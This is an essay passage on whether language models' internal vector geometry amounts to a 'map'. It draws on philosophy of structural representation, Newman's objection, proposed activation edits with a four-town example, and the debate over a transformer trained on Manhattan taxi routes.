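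Agreement across languages looks weak by a different measure. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) compared the distances between 196 basic concepts in 81 languages, computing a rank correlation for every pair of languages. The average correlation was only about 0.09 in one multilingual model and 0.07 in another, though every group of concepts tested still agreed better across languages than it did with shuffled labels. Concepts to do with nature and motion agreed less than social and cultural ones, which fits poorly with the idea that a shared physical world drives the convergence.

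Part of the disagreement is probably noise, because Wang and colleagues gave the models single words without context, and the models are likely to be weaker in languages with little training text. Their measure also counts all distances equally, including those between unrelated concepts such as "four" and "river". Word translation can succeed even when these large distances differ between the languages, because it only requires each word to land closer to its translation than to other words.

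## Whether preserved relations amount to a map

Suppose a network's vectors preserve the relations between places, months or family members. Does the network then have a map of them? The argument that it can goes like this:

1. A map represents its territory by sharing relational structure with it.
2. Some of a network's activations share relational structure with things in the world.
3. The network uses that shared structure.
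4. So the network has a map.

Philosophers call something a structural representation when relations among its parts stand for relations among the things those parts represent.

### Does a map need true distances?

A hypothetical railway runs from Alder to Birch to Cedar to Elm, four towns at the corners of a 3 by 4 km rectangle. The diagram on the station wall shows the towns as evenly spaced dots on a straight line, with Alder and Elm at opposite ends. Alder and Elm are only 3 km apart, although the train travels 11 km between them. Passengers can use the diagram to count stops, but not to judge whether two towns are within walking distance of each other.

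Most people would call this a map. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Newman (1928) even uses the word for a drawing of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted. So a map doesn't have to preserve distances, but it must preserve the relation it represents. A claim that a network has a map is incomplete unless it names that relation. Vectors that preserve only which points are neighbours could be a map of connections, but not of distances.

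A missing orientation, scale or origin seems to matter even less. A walker can turn a paper map until two landmarks line up with the landscape. In a network, training fits the later layers' weights to whatever orientation, scale and origin the activations have. Fixed weights can't correct for an orientation that changes from prompt to prompt, but attention could still compare two towns, because a plain dot product stays the same when both vectors rotate together. A mirror-image map would give a walker correct distances but swap left and right.

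A map needs some way to tell which point stands for which town, since an unlabeled rectangle fits the four towns in four ways. In a language model, the text provides these labels, because the activation for "Alder" occurs where the text contains "Alder".

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, a map requires beyond preserved relations. Robert Cummins held in his 1996 book *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* that isomorphism alone determines what a structure represents, and that use determines only what it is aimed at. Michael Rescorla distinguishes a loose sense of "cognitive map", which covers any mental representation of spatial layout, from a strict sense, in which a cognitive map must represent things the way a paper map does.

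Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, explains that every mark on a paper map has a spatial relation to every other mark, so moving one mark changes all of its relations at once. She calls this structure holistic. A list of sentences such as "Cedar is 3 km from Birch" can contain the same information, but an editor can change one sentence without changing the others, even if they then contradict it. Camp also describes three ways a rat might plan a route using place cells, brain cells that each fire at one location. *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea's reply to Camp, classifies them as follows.

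| How the rat finds a route | Structural representation? | Map? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a list of recorded steps from one place to the next | no | no |
| Replays pieces of past journeys, joins them up and compares how long they take | yes | no |
| Spreads activity from the starting cell to all connected cells until it reaches the goal | yes | yes |

Replay qualifies as structural representation because the rat uses a relation between cells (which ones fire together and how quickly) to track how close the places are to each other. But replay handles each route separately, so Shea agrees with Camp that it isn't a map.

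Vectors have some of this holism automatically, because moving Cedar's vector changes its distance from every other vector. But later layers may respond to only one of those distances, so the test is whether one edit changes all the related answers consistently. The language model that still named Beth as Alice's daughter after an edit changed its answer about who Beth's mother was fails this test.

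There is also a more basic objection to the first premise. *Scientific representation* argues that similarity and isomorphism are common means of representation but don't constitute it, and that theories of scientific representation can't leave out scientists' purposes. A network's activations have no scientist's purpose behind them. The usual reply is that the network's own use of the activations takes the place of a purpose, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

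### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman replied that this amounts to knowing almost nothing, because for any given structure, any collection of things with the right number of members has some system of relations with that structure. *Is Structure Not Enough* concludes that if we knew only structure, observation could establish only how many things there are.

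The same can be done with activations. For any four vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$, one can define the "gap" between two of them as 4 for $a,b$ and for $c,e$, 3 for $b,c$ and for $a,e$, and 5 for the other two pairs. These gaps match the distances between the four towns exactly, but one could define other gaps on the same vectors to match any other table of distances.

Newman anticipated the objection that "gap" is just a list of pairs, not a real relation. He replied that once the things have names, real relations are easy to find too, such as "named by letters from different alphabets". Russell's defenders would then have to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no way to do this when we know only what the relations connect.

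The problem also arises in practice with probing, because a linear probe can fit a few items to any layout, including a shuffled one. Such a fit is as uninformative as the "gap" example, and only the probe's predictions for items left out of the fit are informative.

The standard reply to Newman is that the relation must be one the system itself responds to. Shea argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that isomorphism is too liberal when any relation between the internal items will do, and that an isomorphism helps determine content only if the system uses it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows one of Shea's examples. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to mirror some relation in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences.

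This reply works better for networks than it would have for Russell, whose relations held between events that nobody perceives. Researchers can examine a network's weights and change its activations to find out what it responds to.

The reply does make the second premise harder to establish, because there is no guarantee that a network responds to the straight-line distance between activations. If the next step multiplies activations by a matrix $M$, the distance that matters is

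$$\|M(h_i-h_j)\| .$$

So $M$ can correct a stretched map of the four towns or erase a perfect one. A high RSA score on raw distances therefore supports the argument only if later layers respond to something close to those distances.

One relation can't easily represent two things. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* gives the example of contour lines, whose spacing already represents the steepness of the ground and so can't also represent something unrelated. The raw distance between two city vectors depends on other features as well as location, so it can represent geography only for a later step that picks out the directions encoding location.

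### Does the network use the match?

Williams divides the requirement of use, or exploitation, into two conditions. The network's processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relation, and the network's success must depend on how well that relation matches the world.

For causal sensitivity, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They took a vector that a language model adds when it answers "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital, and added it to activations for other countries. The model then often gave the right capital, such as Beijing for China, although in 37% of cases the vector had no effect. Williams takes this as a hint that models respond to offsets between vectors. He points out that researchers need to test sensitivity to distance, and to each other kind of relation, separately.

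The second condition excludes coincidences. The distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. A match between a language model's vectors and geography may also fail to explain what the model does, and this case is much more plausible than the frog's. Word statistics resemble the world in many ways, so vectors that match geography probably match patterns of co-occurrence too, and the model may rely only on those patterns.

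To decide between them, Williams proposes editing the vectors to fit each structure better without improving their fit to the other, then checking which edit helps the model more. This requires cases where the structures differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital.

Whether an edit helps depends on what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would be false but still the most likely next word. On Williams's account, answering "Warsaw" would be a success for a model trained only to predict text, but a failure for one also trained on people's ratings of whether its answers were helpful and honest.

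Williams therefore criticizes the experiment that moved cities' encoded positions in GPT-Neo on two grounds. It scored answers by whether they were true, although GPT-Neo was trained only to predict text, and it didn't test any rival structure. The second problem is more serious, because the true country is usually also the most likely word after "Tokyo is located in the country of". He concludes that a model trained only on text could in principle exploit a match with the world, but leaves open whether any model does.

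### An edit that would test for distance

To test whether a network uses distances, an experimenter needs edits for which distances and correlated features predict different answers. Suppose a network represents Alder at $(0,0)$, Birch at $(4,0)$, Cedar at $(4,3)$ and Elm at $(0,3)$, and answers questions about which town is nearest to a given town. The experimenter moves Cedar's vector 3 km towards Elm, changing it only along the directions that encode location. If the network uses distances, three answers should change, each at a different point along the move.

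| Question | Answer before | Answer after | Cedar's shift when the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which town is nearest to Cedar? | Birch | Elm | 0.88 km |
| Is Birch or Cedar nearer to Alder? | Birch | Cedar | 1.35 km |
| Is Alder or Cedar nearer to Birch? | Cedar | Alder | 2.65 km |

The answer to whether Birch or Elm is nearer to Alder should stay the same throughout. A network that relied on a shared language would keep all its old answers, because the edit doesn't affect language. One that sorted towns only into east and west should not change its answers at these three points.

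Another useful edit rotates the rectangle by half a turn, exchanging the location parts of Alder's and Cedar's vectors and those of Birch's and Elm's. All four towns change position, but every distance stays the same, so answers about nearness shouldn't change. Exchanging only Alder and Cedar moves those two towns just as far but alters distances, and the town nearest to Alder should become Birch instead of Elm. Both edits use only locations the network already handles, so a change in the answers is less likely to come from unnatural activations.

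Steering a model along its curve of weekdays comes closest to this kind of test, but the answer was a point on that curve, so the model could have produced it from position alone.

### Two readings of the taxi model

Transformers trained on Manhattan taxi routes show how difficult the argument is to apply. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained several in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The best one, trained on random walks, passed the usual checks. Nearly all its top predictions were legal turns, and a linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection 99% of the time.

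Vafa and colleagues argued that predicting legal moves is too easy a test. Suppose a game has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A model that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, would still make legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

A harder test, called compression, checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A perfect model scores 1. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the two trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05.

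Vafa and colleagues also drew a street map from the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just occasional slips. When they forced detours by replacing three quarters of the network's turns with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability, only 51% of its routes were valid. They concluded that the network's internal map was incoherent.

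Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map in the activations of the same network. They averaged the activations for each intersection to get its vector. At layer 18, these vectors identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A linear readout at layer 6 predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an $R^2$ of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for a network with random weights. The network also encodes the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted one intersection's vector and then a move, the correct next intersection's vector grew most for 77% of streets.

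They attribute the illegal moves to interference. The intersection vectors occupy a small part of the activation space, so many of them overlap. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, the vector for another intersection can become more active and promote a turn that isn't legal at the taxi's actual location. This happens mostly on long trips, which were rare in the training data. The taxi typically started 9 moves from its destination in training and 32 in the test. Points at least 60 moves into a trip with at least 20 still to go made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes. They made up 5% of positions in the test but accounted for 57% of the test trips that left the street network.

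The compression score also depends on trip length. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the activations still identified the correct intersection for both routes almost every time. When they kept adding the correct intersection's vector during each trip, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

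For the random-walk network, this is strong evidence against an incoherent internal map. It doesn't explain everything, since a compression score of 0.69 is still well below 1. Vafa and colleagues may also be right about the other two networks, in which only 13% and 17% of intersections reach the same 90% accuracy. The two groups are also partly answering different questions. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the map by the routes a network allows, while Beckmann and colleagues look for the map inside the network. A network could contain a good map and still repeatedly fail to track its position on it.

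The taxi network preserves connections better than distances, rather like the railway diagram. Among pairs of intersections with the same legal moves, the closest fifth have an average cosine similarity of 0.29 and the farthest fifth 0.21, so distance on the street map makes only a small difference.

The main evidence that the network uses its intersection vectors to choose moves is a "teleportation" test. With the taxi one move from its goal, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the vector for the taxi's intersection with the vector for another intersection next to the same goal. In 93% of 200 scenes, the network chose the move that was correct from the new intersection. With vectors for random intersections, it did so in 8% of scenes.

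Beckmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses its map. The test shows that the encoded position controls the next move, but a network with only a table of neighbouring intersections and the moves between them could also pass it. In an appendix, they state that they haven't shown causal use of the encoded spatial layout. As evidence that the network uses spatial information, they point to its "goal compass", a pair of directions that encode the bearing to the destination. With the compass erased, the taxi reached 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%, although more than 99% of its moves were still legal.

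Bearing and distance are different relations, and it remains unclear whether the network computes the bearing from its encoded layout. The taxi network also isn't a test case for whether an encoding without readable coordinates is a map, because its coordinates are easy to read.

### When no probe can read the coordinates

An encoding's orientation may change from prompt to prompt, so that no single linear probe can read coordinates from it, even though its distances are correct within each prompt. The best argument for calling such an encoding a map is that it lacks only a fixed orientation, which the reader of a paper map has to supply anyway. Which town is nearer and which route is shortest don't depend on how the map is turned. If moving one vector changed all the related answers at the right points, the encoding would also have the holism that Camp describes. Denying that it is a map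 because a linear regression fails would make the answer depend on the experimenter's choice of tool.

The best argument against calling preserved relations a map is that the mileage table at the back of a road atlas contains the same distances, and no one calls it a map. A network's vectors would be more than such a table if the network used the whole arrangement to answer questions. No experiment seems to show this for an encoding without readable coordinates. Where researchers have looked, language models have often combined stored pairwise relations instead, or not used the layouts they formed from a prompt.

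Even if a network did pass, calling its encoding a "map" might imply less than it seems to. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that structural representations occur even in plants, so having one isn't enough for a mental representation. The encoding could still be called a map, since paper maps aren't mental either, but that wouldn't be enough to infer that the network thinks about places as people do.

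The mileage-table objection is the stronger one, and for now it favours not calling purely relational encodings maps. It could lose its force quickly, because the edits to the four towns can be made one prompt at a time and don't need a shared coordinate frame.
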